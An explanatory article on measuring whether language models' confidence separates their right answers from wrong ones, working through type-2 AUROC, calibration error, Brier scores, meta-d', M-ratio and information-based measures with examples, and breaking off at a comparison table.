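# Measuring whether language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones: type-2 AUROC, meta-d' and comparisons with people

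## Confidence that is accurate on average and confidence that picks out errors

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. Psychologists measure it by asking people many questions, having them rate their confidence in each answer, and comparing those ratings with whether the answers were right. The method is old, and so is the finding that people are only moderately good at judging their own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote the early psychologist Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rise together but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also attach a confidence to each answer. Since 2025, researchers have used the psychologists' measures to test whether that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

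Confidence can be accurate on average and still fail to pick out errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, illustrates this with two imaginary models that answer the same factual questions. Model A gives 90% confidence every time and gets 90% of the questions right. Model B gives 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% right. A's average confidence matches its accuracy, but its 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 have the same confidence as the 900 right ones, so confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust. B is overconfident, since its confidence averages 88%, eight points above its accuracy. But discarding B's 60% answers removes every error and leaves 800 correct answers out of 1,000.

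Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, plot results for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence was higher than its accuracy, and a random correct answer had a 0.778 probability of carrying higher confidence than a random incorrect one. That probability is the type-2 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly even when it is far too high on the wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a participant who puts 99% on every wrong answer and a higher number on every right one. A user who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled, but could sort the answers without a mistake after learning what it meant.

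### The terms

Answering a question, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, is the *type-1 task*, and the confidence reported in that answer is the *type-2 judgement*. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. *Metacognitive bias* is the tendency to report high or low confidence overall, whether or not the answers are correct. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

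Bias and calibration are closely related, and Fleming and Lau list "calibration" among the other names for bias. Any rating scale can show bias, meaning a tendency to report high or low confidence. Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities, because anyone can compare a stated 0.7 with how often such answers were right, while a "4" on a four-point scale means little outside the experiment.

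*Metacognitive efficiency* is sensitivity relative to the level that performance on the type-1 task makes possible. Fleming and Lau explain why this measure is needed with the example of a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task. The person's right answers are all lucky guesses, and the person has no information that separates them from the wrong ones. Sensitivity must then be zero, however good the person's self-knowledge is on other tasks. Because skill at the task limits sensitivity, the same person will look more self-aware on an easy test than on a hard one.

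A single self-rating cannot measure any of this. Someone who rates their own memory 9 out of 10 and then does badly may be reluctant to give low marks, or may have no idea how good their memory is. Only confidence ratings for each answer can distinguish these explanations. Terms also vary between papers. "Discrimination" and "resolution" usually mean sensitivity, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses "discrimination" for type-2 AUROC and keeps "metacognitive sensitivity" for measures that take type-1 performance into account.

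### Calibration error and the Brier score

Most research on language models has judged confidence by calibration. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which found that training on human feedback had worsened the model's calibration. Prominent benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, also report calibration error as a central result.

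The usual summary of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Model A's answers all fall into one bin with no gap, so its ECE is zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* proves that any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy scores zero. ECE also depends on the set of questions. If Model A got 50% right on a harder set, the same constant 90% confidence would be 40 percentage points too high.

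Model B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 5 points on four-fifths of its answers and by 60 points on the rest, so its ECE is 16 points. Model C, which gives 96% confidence every time and gets 80% right, also has an ECE of 16 points, though its confidence is as uninformative as Model A's. ECE cannot distinguish B from C because it mixes the overall level of confidence with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

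The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) prefers it to ECE because it is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise it. A model therefore can't get the best score by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as it can with ECE.

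| Model | Share correct | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | always 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% | 95% if right, 60% if wrong | 0.16 | 0.074 | 1.0 |
| C | 80% | always 96% | 0.16 | 0.186 | 0.5 |

B now narrowly beats A on the Brier score. Fleming and Lau give the standard decomposition of the score, which is outcome variance plus calibration error minus resolution. Outcome variance depends only on the proportion of answers that are right, and it is largest at 50%. Resolution is how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. The sum is 0.09 + 0 − 0 for A and 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16 for B. B has a higher outcome variance because it answers more questions wrongly, but its resolution cancels that term because its confidence flags every error. A single Brier score therefore mixes knowledge of the subject with the calibration and resolution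 of the confidence.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment, because AUROC measures only ranking, and a person who reads "80%" needs the number to mean 80%. That is a fair point about a user who sees one answer at a time, but poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. An engineer with a record of B's past answers could relabel 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, and B would be calibrated for as long as new questions resembled the old ones. Relabelling can't help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence and would still do so afterwards.

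A model's confidence can be accurate on average without picking out its errors, and it can pick out errors without being accurate on average. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites several studies in which the two abilities correlate only weakly across many kinds of confidence score. It also finds that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

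### Two bell curves and a criterion

Psychologists had already faced a similar problem in studying perception, where the share of correct answers depends on both an observer's ability and any bias towards one response. Signal detection theory separates the two. This account follows Maniscalco and Lau's *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014).

Suppose an observer has to sort sentences into negative and positive. Each sentence produces some internal evidence, which we can picture as a point on a line, further right for more positive. The evidence is noisy, so the points for negative sentences form a bell curve, and the points for positive sentences form an overlapping bell curve of the same width, centered further right. The observer picks a point on the line, called the *criterion*, and answers "positive" whenever the evidence lies to the right of it. Answering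 "positive" to a positive sentence is a hit, and answering "positive" to a negative sentence is a false alarm.

The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"). It measures skill at telling the two kinds of sentence apart, and it follows from two observed proportions:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The criterion is c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

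An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0, midway between the curves. If the observer becomes more reluctant to answer "positive" and moves the criterion one standard deviation to the right, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2%. With equal numbers of each kind of sentence, accuracy drops from 84% to about 74%. But d' is still 2, because the observer can tell the sentences apart as well as before.

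In the same model, the observer rates confidence by setting further criteria on both sides of the main one. Evidence far from the main criterion on either side gets a high rating. Moving the outer criteria towards the middle raises confidence overall, which is a pure form of metacognitive bias.

The arithmetic is valid only if there are two kinds of stimulus, two possible responses and, in this simple version, bell curves of equal width. Cacioli points out that open factual questions don't meet the first two conditions. A model asked for the capital of a country is not choosing between two responses, and there is no second kind of stimulus to produce the other curve.

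### From correlations to meta-d'

In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner extended this scheme from events in the outside world to the observer's own answers. In the type-2 version, the observer tries to detect which of their answers are correct. High confidence in a correct answer is a type-2 hit, and high confidence in an incorrect one is a type-2 false alarm.

Memory researchers mostly used a simpler method and correlated confidence with accuracy. The *phi* coefficient is the Pearson correlation when correct and incorrect answers are coded 1 and 0, and high and low confidence are coded the same way. The *gamma* coefficient uses pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect answer. If C is the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence and D the number in which it has the lower, gamma is (C − D)/(C + D). Nelson argued for gamma in an influential 1984 article. It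 needs only ratings that can be ordered, it can reach its maximum of 1 in most circumstances, and it works on tables with different numbers of rows and columns.

Gamma ignores ties, so it can rise when confidence ratings become less detailed. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, work through an invented participant who recalls 30 of 50 words, having rated in advance the chance of recalling each. With the ratings in ten bins, C is 554, D is 28 and gamma is 0.904. Merging the same ratings into five bins raises gamma to 0.915, and reducing them to "below 50" and "50 or above" raises it to 0.932. Type-2 AUROC counts each tie as half, and it falls from 0.94 to 0.93 to 0.84 across the same three groupings.

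Bias was the more serious complaint. Fleming and Lau imagine a person of middling ability who rates every answer "low" out of modesty. Because the ratings never vary, they cannot correlate with accuracy, even if the person senses which answers are right. Fleming and Lau also cite simulations by Masson and Rotello in which gamma shifted with the tendency to use high or low ratings. A lower gamma in patients than in healthy people may therefore mean only that the patients are more cautious.

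The obvious repair, computing a d' for the type-2 task from type-2 hits and false alarms, failed because d' assumes two bell curves of equal width. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore showed in 2003 that when the two kinds of stimulus produce such curves, the distributions of evidence behind correct and incorrect answers differ in width and are far from bell-shaped. Type-2 AUROC assumes no particular shape, but Galvin and colleagues also showed that it changes with type-1 d' and with the placement of the type-1 criterion, so we cannot use it alone to compare people of different skill.

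In signal detection theory, an observer's d' and criterion determine the best possible pattern of type-2 hits and false alarms. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, used this relationship to calculate meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. In their visual experiment, people came close to the ideal but fell significantly short of it. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, describe the ratio of meta-d' to d' as the gold standard for measuring metacognitive efficiency, though they list recent challenges to it.

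Higham and Higham found that gamma was still the most common measure of its kind in 2018. Rahnev (2024) objected that researchers had mostly assumed the properties of all these measures instead of testing them.

Multiple-choice questions can distort measures of metacognitive sensitivity, a flaw that psychologists recognised late and that matters for language models because so many of their benchmarks are multiple-choice. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, pooled six experiments in which students answered four-option mathematics problems and rated their confidence. Better students also had better metacognitive sensitivity. Simulations suggested that this was because weaker students guess more, and when a guess is correct, their justifiably low confidence in it lowers their sensitivity score. In a final experiment,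 skill and sensitivity were linked when the questions were multiple-choice, but not when students had to write their own answers. The problem affected signal detection measures as well as gamma.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

People's confidence is measured by what they report, but researchers have to choose how to measure a language model's confidence. *Verbalised confidence* is the confidence a model states in its output, usually as a number, when prompted. *Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer (the words or pieces of words it generates one at a time).

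On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can measure confidence by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D". For longer answers, Cacioli averages the log probability over all the tokens, and describes the result as a measure of fluency that reflects more than the quality of the answer. In P(True), the researcher gives the answer back to the model, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "true" relative to "false". Some researchers sample several answers to the same question and use their agreement as the confidence.

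Verbalised confidence needs no access to a model's internals, so it is the default for models that people can reach only through a chat window or a paid interface. It is also coarse, which leaves many answers tied at the same rating. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

A model's stated confidence and its internal confidence can be almost unrelated. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compares them in machine translation and finds little to no correlation in either of two models, although the two kinds of confidence performed about equally well as measures. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 30 models and 10 tasks and finds a closer association on easier tasks and in stronger base models, meaning models before any training to follow instructions. It describes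 stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence.

The evidence is mixed on whether token probabilities or verbalised scores are the better source of confidence. Steyvers and Peters write that studies consistently find greater metacognitive sensitivity in token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews comparisons that reached different conclusions, including one by Tian and colleagues in which verbalised scores were better calibrated. Part of the conflict may come from comparing sensitivity in one study with calibration in another. But the 2026 paper also shows that which source does better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

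Another possibility is that the two numbers measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), verbalised confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. With token probabilities, the two kinds of prediction were closely aligned. The gap for verbalised confidence appeared in four ordinary models and four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that result holds up, a model that scores poorly on verbalised confidence may still have information about its errors in its token probabilities.

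## How type-2 AUROC, meta-d' and their information-based alternative are calculated

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and rates its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low.

| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| Incorrect | 9 | 9 | 12 | 30 |

To find the type-2 AUROC, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The 50 correct answers with high confidence each outrank the 21 incorrect answers rated medium or low, which is 1,050 pairs. The 15 correct answers with medium confidence outrank the 12 incorrect answers rated low, which is another 180. A further 645 pairs are ties (50 × 9, 15 × 9 and 5 × 12), and each tie counts half:

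type-2 AUROC = (1,230 + 645/2) / 2,100 = 1,552.5 / 2,100 = 0.739

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", and the same number can be calculated as an area on a graph. Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, describe splitting the confidence scale at each possible place, plotting one point for each split, and adding the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The horizontal axis shows the share of incorrect answers that count as confident, and the vertical axis shows the share of correct ones. If only "high" counts as confident, the shares are 9/30 = 0.3 of the incorrect answers and 50/70 = 0.714 of the correct ones. If "medium" counts too, they are 0.6 and 0.929. Straight lines through the four points enclose an area of 0.107 + 0.246 + 0.386 = 0.739. Joining the points with straight lines has the same effect as counting ties as half.

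This calculation works for any type of question, including true-or-false, multiple-choice and open questions, as long as someone can mark each answer right or wrong.

### Why better performance raises the score

Signal detection theory gives the best score an observer of a given skill can reach. In the example of the observer who sorts sentences into negative and positive, zero can be set midway between the two bell curves. Evidence from positive sentences then centres on d'/2 and evidence from negative sentences on −d'/2. If the observer has no bias towards either answer, they answer "positive" when the evidence is above zero, and they report high confidence when it is further than a threshold t from zero in either direction. This observer is ideal in the sense that their confidence uses exactly the same evidence as their answer.

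Write Φ for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point, so that Φ undoes the z used in the formula for d'. A positive sentence gets the right answer with probability Φ(d'/2), and it gets a right answer with high confidence with probability Φ(d'/2 − t). The type-2 hit rate, meaning the share of right answers that carry high confidence, is therefore

H2 = Φ(d'/2 − t) / Φ(d'/2)

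A wrong answer to a positive sentence requires evidence below zero, and a confident wrong answer requires evidence below −t. The type-2 false-alarm rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that carry high confidence, is

F2 = Φ(−d'/2 − t) / Φ(−d'/2)

Negative sentences are the mirror image and have the same rates. With d' = 2 and t = 1, H2 is Φ(0)/Φ(1) = 0.500/0.841 = 0.594, and F2 is Φ(−2)/Φ(−1) = 0.023/0.159 = 0.143. Here are the results for three levels of skill, all with the threshold at 1:

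| d' | Share correct | H2 | F2 | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.446 | 0.217 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.594 | 0.143 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.741 | 0.093 | 0.82 |

All three observers have perfect insight into their own evidence and use the same threshold, so the rise in metacognitive sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.82 comes only from better performance on the type-1 task.

Fleming and Lau mention that researchers can avoid the effect of skill by adjusting the difficulty until everyone performs equally well, then comparing type-2 AUROC directly. This is practical in a vision laboratory, where the experimenter can adjust the contrast for each person. With language models, it would mean giving stronger models harder questions, so the models would no longer be answering the same questions.

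### What a coarse scale does to type-2 AUROC

The observers in the table had only two confidence levels. With one threshold the graph has a single point between the corners, and the area under the two straight lines is

type-2 AUROC = (1 + H2 − F2) / 2

For d' = 2 and t = 1, the type-2 AUROC is (1 + 0.594 − 0.143)/2 = 0.73. If the same ideal observer becomes more cautious and moves the threshold to t = 2, H2 drops to 0.189, F2 drops to 0.009, and the type-2 AUROC falls to 0.59. The observer's evidence and answers are unchanged, and only the share of answers given the high rating differs, falling from 52% to 16%.

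Fleming and Lau call type-2 AUROC bias-free, meaning that a general tendency towards high or low ratings doesn't affect it. This holds for the full curve, but two confidence levels give only one point on it, and the straight lines joining that point to the ends of the curve miss some of the area underneath. An ideal observer with d' = 2 and an unlimited number of levels would score 0.80. Four levels, with thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, lower the score to 0.78. With two levels, even the best threshold gives 0.73.

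The 100-answer table shows the same loss. Merging medium with low reduces the type-2 AUROC from 0.739 to 0.707, and merging medium with high reduces it to 0.664.

This matters when comparing verbalised confidence with token-probability confidence, because verbalised confidence is coarser. If a model stated only two different numbers, token probabilities could score 0.80 and the stated numbers 0.73, even if both carried the same information about errors. If the model rarely used one of those numbers, the second score could fall to 0.59. A published gap of that size isn't good evidence about self-knowledge unless the researchers have put both sources on the same scale.

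### Working backwards to meta-d'

Meta-d' comes from running the formulas for H2 and F2 in the other direction, from observed ratings to an ideal observer's d'.

Take an observer with d' = 2 who gives high confidence to 0.504 of right answers and 0.184 of wrong ones. For each candidate d', choose the threshold that gives the correct H2 and see what F2 follows:

| Candidate d' | Threshold giving H2 = 0.504 | Resulting F2 |
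|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 0.090 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.184 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.267 |

An ideal observer with d' = 2 who was this confident about right answers would be confident about only 9% of wrong ones. The real observer is confident about 18%, which is what an ideal observer with d' = 1.4 would do. Meta-d' is therefore 1.4, and

M-ratio = meta-d' / d' = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7

Only one candidate can fit a given point because, as Fleming and Lau explain, the ideal curves for different values of d' never cross. The method also works for the cautious observer whose type-2 AUROC fell to 0.59. That observer's rates, 0.189 and 0.009, match an ideal observer with d' = 2 and a threshold of 2, so meta-d' is still 2 and M-ratio is still 1.

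M-ratio can distinguish between observers who have the same type-2 AUROC. Suppose one observer has d' = 1 and ideal confidence, while another has d' = 2 but a meta-d' of 1. If both use a threshold equivalent to t = 1, they have the same H2 and F2, and both have a type-2 AUROC of 0.61. Their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5, because the second observer has more information about which answers are right but uses only half of it in its confidence ratings.

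Fleming and Lau read an M-ratio of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence behind the decision lost by the time the observer rates confidence. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulates such a loss by giving an observer a d' of 2 and adding random noise to the evidence used for confidence, but not to the evidence used for the answer. The answers are as good as before, but M-ratio drops to about 0.64. M-ratio would also drop if the observer's confidence thresholds varied from one question to the next, and Fleming and Lau note that meta-d' can't distinguish this from noisy evidence.

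M-ratio can also exceed 1. People sometimes notice a mistake just after pressing the button, so their confidence draws on evidence that arrived too late for the answer. In one simulation in *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023), an observer with a d' of 1 receives much better evidence after deciding, and M-ratio reaches 4.5. A language model that works through a problem again before stating its confidence could in principle get a ratio above 1 in the same way.

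M-ratio is unstable when d' is small, because it divides meta-d' by d'. If d' is 0.1 and meta-d' is 0.3, M-ratio is 3, though both numbers may be little more than noise. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that even among people who had given at least 400 answers and had a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Some researchers instead use the difference, meta-d' − d', which is −0.6 for the observer in the earlier example. Others take the logarithm of the ratio or cap it at fixed limits.

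The same correction works for other measures. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, divides the observed type-2 AUROC by the value that signal detection theory predicts from the observer's d' and criterion. The observer in the example has an observed value of (1 + 0.504 − 0.184)/2 = 0.66. An ideal observer with the same d' and a threshold of 1 scores 0.73, so the ratio is 0.91. This ratio can't be compared directly with an M-ratio of 0.7, because confidence ratings unrelated to accuracy would give an M-ratio of 0 but a type-2 AUROC of 0.5, which is a ratio of about 0.69.

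### Fitting meta-d' to real ratings

Real data rarely have one threshold and no bias. Fleming's tutorial gives the counts for one imaginary participant with a three-point scale, shown here as if the task were sorting sentences:

| | "Negative", 3 | "Negative", 2 | "Negative", 1 | "Positive", 1 | "Positive", 2 | "Positive", 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentence | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
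| Positive sentence | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The columns run from complete confidence in "negative" to complete confidence in "positive". If we ignore the ratings, the hit rate is 128/146 and the false-alarm rate is 16/186, which give a d' of 2.52 and a criterion of 0.10.

Confidence ratings differ between the two answers. When the participant says "negative", 59% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones get the top rating. For "positive", 70% and 6% do. The model therefore has separate confidence criteria for each answer. With k confidence levels, each answer has k − 1 criteria, so the model here has four criteria and a single meta-d', or five unknowns in all. Fleming's HMeta-d software can also fit a separate meta-d' for each answer, in case someone judges their own accuracy better for one answer than for the other.

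The standard method fixes the relative criterion, c' = c/d', at its observed value, so each candidate meta-d' determines the main criterion. The ideal type-2 rates depend on where that criterion lies, and if it could move freely, the fit might explain the ratings by a bias that the answers don't show. Here c' is 0.10/2.52, or about 0.04, so a candidate with a meta-d' of 2 must have its main criterion at about 0.08.

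For each set of values, the model gives the probability of every rating, given the sentence and the answer. For example, if meta-c is the main criterion and c₃ is the boundary for the top rating, the probability that a correct "positive" gets a 3 is

P(3 | positive sentence, "positive") = Φ(meta-d'/2 − c₃) / Φ(meta-d'/2 − meta-c)

This is the earlier formula for H2 with a movable main criterion. The one-threshold example had two rates and two unknowns, so an exact match was possible. The table has eight independent proportions and five unknowns, so in general no values of the unknowns reproduce all the proportions. The fit instead uses *maximum likelihood*, choosing the values that maximize the product of the cell probabilities, each raised to the power of its cell's count. A computer finds these values by repeated small adjustments, keeping the criteria in order along the line.

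Confident mistakes are rare, so their cells can be empty, which can push the estimates to extremes. One such cell in the table has a count of 1 and could easily have had 0. The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every cell before fitting. Fleming adds 0.25 in his tests of the standard method, and Sherman and Seth add 0.5. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which applies meta-d' to language models, also adds 0.5, because models often report extreme values such as 100%. The addition matters little with plenty of data, but it changes small counts a good deal. Among the 16 wrong "positive" answers in the table, adding 0.5 to each of the three cells raises the share with top confidence from 6% to 9%.

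### Estimating a whole group with HMeta-d

Psychologists usually want to compare groups, such as patients and healthy people. The older method fits each person's data separately and compares the groups' average ratios. This gives a ratio based on 50 answers as much weight as one based on 500, even though it is far less certain.

HMeta-d fits everyone at once, assuming that the logarithms of people's M-ratios form a bell curve. It estimates the curve's centre and spread together with each person's own values. On a log scale, ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from 1. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before any data. The prior for the group's centre is a standard bell curve on the log scale, which puts 95% of its weight on ratios between about 0.14 and 7. A sampling program draws thousands of combinations of values in proportion to how well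 they fit both the prior and the data. The middle 95% of the draws for the group's ratio form its credible interval.

The estimates for people with few answers draw on data from the rest of the group and move towards the group's estimate. Empty cells no longer need padding. But because each person's estimate depends on everyone else's, Fleming warns against putting the individual values into an ordinary t-test, which assumes they are independent.

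He compared the methods on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio was 1. With fewer than about 200 answers per person, fitting each person separately led too often to the false conclusion that the group's M-ratio differed from 1. HMeta-d kept the rate of such errors acceptably low with as few as about 50 answers per person. With around 20 answers and a high d', every method overestimated the ratio.

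Researchers studying one language model can't pool data across a group, but they can ask the model as many questions as their budget allows. They need many questions when the model performs well, because an observer with a d' of 3 makes only about 7 mistakes in 100 answers and each fit needs mistakes at every confidence level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* used HMeta-d with 10,000 sentences for most of its estimates and 20,000 for a task where d' was above 3.

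### What the bell curves assume

Meta-d' requires a two-way choice and also assumes that the evidence follows a particular distribution. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, describe this distribution as a truncated bell curve, the part of the curve on one side of the criterion. That may be reasonable when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, because the evidence builds up gradually. It is less plausible for general knowledge, where people often either know the answer or are guessing, and their confidence ratings pile up at both ends of the scale.

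M-ratio can mislead when the evidence doesn't have the bell-shaped distribution that the formula assumes. Meyen and colleagues give an example with 400 two-choice answers, 70% of them correct, in which some ratings mark almost pure guesses and others mark near-certainty. The d' is 1.05 and meta-d' is 1.9, so M-ratio is 1.8. This would mean that the observer has nearly twice as much information for judging the answers as for giving them, but it may instead mean that the evidence wasn't bell-shaped and the formula's ideal observer was the wrong standard. Meyen and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing people with algorithms, because the two may have evidence with quite different distributions.

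### Metacognitive information

Dayan proposed a measure that needs neither bell curves nor a two-way choice. It is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. The unit is the bit, and if a proportion p of answers is correct, the uncertainty (or *entropy*) is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 50% correct this is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. It is 0.881 bits at 70%, 0.469 at 90%, and 0 at 100%. Metacognitive information, which Dayan calls meta-I, is the entropy before seeing the confidence minus the average entropy afterwards:

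meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

For the 100 answers at the start of the section, the calculation needs only the share correct at each level.

| Confidence | Answers | Share correct | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 84.7% | 0.616 bits |
| Medium | 24 | 62.5% | 0.954 bits |
| Low | 17 | 29.4% | 0.874 bits |

The average remaining entropy is 0.59 × 0.616 + 0.24 × 0.954 + 0.17 × 0.874 = 0.741 bits. Meta-I is 0.881 − 0.741 = 0.140 bits. Dividing by the initial entropy gives *normalised metacognitive information*:

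meta-I₂ᵣ = 0.140 / 0.881 = 0.159

Confidence removes about 16% of the uncertainty about which answers are correct. The ratio is 0 if confidence removes none of this uncertainty and 1 if it identifies every error. Cacioli uses the ratio for language models' answers to open questions, for which meta-d' is not properly defined. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) uses a version of it alongside type-2 AUROC.

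Metacognitive information does not depend on the names of the confidence levels. If the model in the table had swapped "high" and "low", its type-2 AUROC would fall from 0.739 to 0.261, which is worse than chance. Its metacognitive information would still be 0.140 bits, since a person who knew about the swap could use the ratings just as well. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* lists the lack of assumptions about order as an advantage. It is a drawback for a user who takes "high" to mean high, so researchers who report this measure should also check that accuracy rises with confidence.

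More confidence levels can only increase the raw value. Merging medium and low in the table reduces meta-I from 0.140 to 0.108 bits. Dayan regards this as a merit, because someone who can reliably tell 80% certainty from 90% knows more than someone who can't. But two models are comparable only if the researcher sorts their confidence into similar bins. Cacioli does this by ranking each model's answers by token-probability confidence and dividing the ranking into eight bins of equal size.

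### Small samples and the shuffling correction

Estimates of metacognitive information tend to be too high because they can't go below zero, so chance patterns in the ratings never cancel out. The simplest example has two answers, one right and one wrong, with the confidence in each decided by a coin toss. Half the time, both answers get the same rating and the estimate is 0 bits. The other half, the ratings differ and appear to identify the mistake perfectly, so the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore half a bit, even though the ratings contain no information.

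The problem shrinks with more answers and grows with more confidence levels. For 100 answers in the table's proportions, random ratings would give about 0.015 bits on average. With ten equally common confidence levels, they would give about 0.07 bits, half the table's total of 0.140.

Dayan corrects for this by shuffling the ratings among the answers at random and calculating the information again. For the table, each shuffle keeps the 70 right and 30 wrong answers and the 59 high, 24 medium and 17 low ratings, but changes which answers get which ratings. Any information that remains is due to chance. Cacioli repeats this 2,000 times and subtracts the average from the original estimate. For the table, that would lower meta-I from 0.140 to about 0.125 bits, and the normalised value from 0.16 to 0.14. In the example with two answers, the correction works exactly. When the ratings differ, every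 shuffle also gives 1 bit, so the corrected value is 0.

To correct the bias, Meyen and colleagues instead treat the observed table as if it were the truth, draw many new samples from it, measure how far the estimates from those samples overshoot, and subtract the overshoot. No method removes the bias completely, and either correction can produce a slightly negative number, which means the ratings did no better than chance.

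### Information and skill

Dividing by the entropy of correctness adjusts for accuracy, but more weakly than M-ratio does. As accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the entropy falls only from 1 to 0.881, so the division hardly changes the ranking of models in that range. Cacioli notes that the normalised measure and type-2 AUROC lead to the same conclusions for models of similar accuracy.

An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 whatever its d', but its normalised information value changes with d'. With a d' of 1 and unlimited confidence levels, Dayan's figures give 0.052 bits out of a possible 0.89, a normalised value of 0.06. With a d' of 2, the same calculation gives 0.117 bits out of 0.631, or 0.19. So a low normalised value doesn't by itself indicate poor self-knowledge, and a model can score higher just because it is better at the task.

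Two other versions try to deal with this, and both suit tasks with a fixed set of answers. Dayan's alternative, meta-I₁ᵣ, divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d' would provide. It behaves much like M-ratio and again assumes bell curves. The *relative metainformation* of Meyen and colleagues instead divides by the largest amount of information possible at a given accuracy. In a two-choice task at 70% accuracy, an observer reaches this maximum by being certain and right on 40 questions out of 100 and guessing on the other 60. Confidence then reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right from 0.88 bits to 0.60, so the maximum is 0.28 bits.

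It can't be higher, because an observer who knew that an answer was wrong would switch to the other one. For the same reason, an observer who makes mistakes but answers sensibly can't reach a normalised value of 1 in a two-choice task. A value of 1 is possible on open questions, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't supply the right one.

Four different measures are all called efficiency, but they are not interchangeable. In an example of 400 answers from Meyen and colleagues, the confidence ratings provide 0.14 bits, which is 16% of the total uncertainty, 50% of the maximum for that accuracy, and 2.5 times what the ideal observer with bell curves would provide. M-ratio for the same answers is 1.8.

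### What each measure needs and what it corrects for

Rahnev lists three things that a measure of metacognitive ability should ideally not depend on: task performance, bias towards one of the answers, and the general level of confidence. The last column shows what each measure corrects for in theory. In human data, M-ratio depends on performance more than it should in theory.

| Measure | Two-way choice needed? | Distributional assumptions | Corrects for |
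|---|---|---|---|
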